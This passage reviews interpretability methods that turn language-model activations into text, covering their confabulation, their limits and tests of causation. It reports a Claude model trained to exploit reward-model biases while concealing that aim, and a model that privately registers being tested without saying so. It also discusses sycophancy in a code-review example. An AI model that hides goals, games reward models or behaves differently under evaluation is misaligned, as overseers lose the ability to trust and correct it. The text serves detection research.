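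On many other tests, a decoder may only be reconstructing the text that the model has read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat the decoders on standard tests of this kind. If a decoder is given activations from halfway through a hesitant review and describes the code reviewer as hesitant, it might have learned this from the review. Researchers should use activations from before the review begins and compare the decoder with a strong model that reads the same text.

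Specialised questions may not need a decoder. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and other parts of the method, but the oracles they trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They also found that some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one sycophancy test, this reduced an oracle's accuracy to 50%, even though its relative preference for "yes" was stronger for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time. So if an oracle answered "no" to "Does the assistant see itself as junior?", that would be very weak evidence unless it was compared with the oracle's answers on other cases.

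### Descriptions without a question

Asking whether the assistant sees itself as junior also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together at Anthropic. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and a reconstructor *R* turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

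‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

so a description is successful if it allows the reconstructor to recover the activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for straying too far from that style.

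One of their tests comes close to finding a latent self-narrative. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had failed to detect the same aim in a similar model. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes identified it, even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent gave the model an uncued task, a request for a recipe. The model added chocolate, and the descriptions of its activations identified this as a known reward model bias.

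However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under study, which had learned about these biases from documents. It might have detected evidence of chocolate in a recipe and connected this to the biases using its own earlier training. Starting the verbaliser from a copy that had not been trained on those documents, as in the biography test for activation oracles, would help to rule this out. The choice of layer also mattered, as text from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model.

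Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any mentioned an evaluation. At least one did in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

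Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the activations might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Similarly, if descriptions decoded from a model's activations during a code review mentioned a nervous newcomer, they might refer to the model or to the kind of text in which nervous newcomers appear.

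### How often decoders invent details

Natural language autoencoders make up many details in their descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered classification questions about the original text 79% to 86% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the individual claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, the description of a sentence with a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, instead contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

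These percentages need careful interpretation. A latent self-narrative is by definition absent from the text, so a correct statement that the model regards itself as junior would count as unsupported. But the invented names are plainly mistakes, and a decoder that makes up names could just as easily make up a personality.

More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why good reconstruction doesn't ensure accuracy. A monitor model picked the true description of an activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description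 containing one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%).

There are a few ways to reduce the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle the same question ten times and kept only the answers on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. In the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 100 secret words, the filter would leave about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 correct and 53 wrong without it. The filter can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time, such as always describing an assistant as eager to please.

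Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, which excludes most claims about how a model regards itself.

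Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The text-only comparison should therefore use the strongest model available.

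### From a description to a cause

Even a true description may not explain the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

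They then asked AI agents to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse features gave no better predictions than reading the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The models were small and open, and the agents could read activations but not change them. Still, the words "junior employee" in a description are not enough to conclude that this is why the reviewer approved the bug.

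The autoencoder can also help with an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the references to rabbits into references to mice. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

Δ = *R*(*z*<sub>edited</sub>) − *R*(*z*<sub>original</sub>)

About half the time, this successfully changed the rhyme.

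To test the code reviewer, researchers could change "junior" to "senior" in a description decoded just before the verdict, and edit an irrelevant detail as a control. If only the change of rank made the model block the payment code, rank would be a plausible cause. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a vector made from an edited description carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had contained it. Researchers should therefore also ablate the "junior" direction during unedited reviews. If the verdicts stay the same, the decoder may have invented the junior employee, or the model may represent one without using that representation to reach its verdict.
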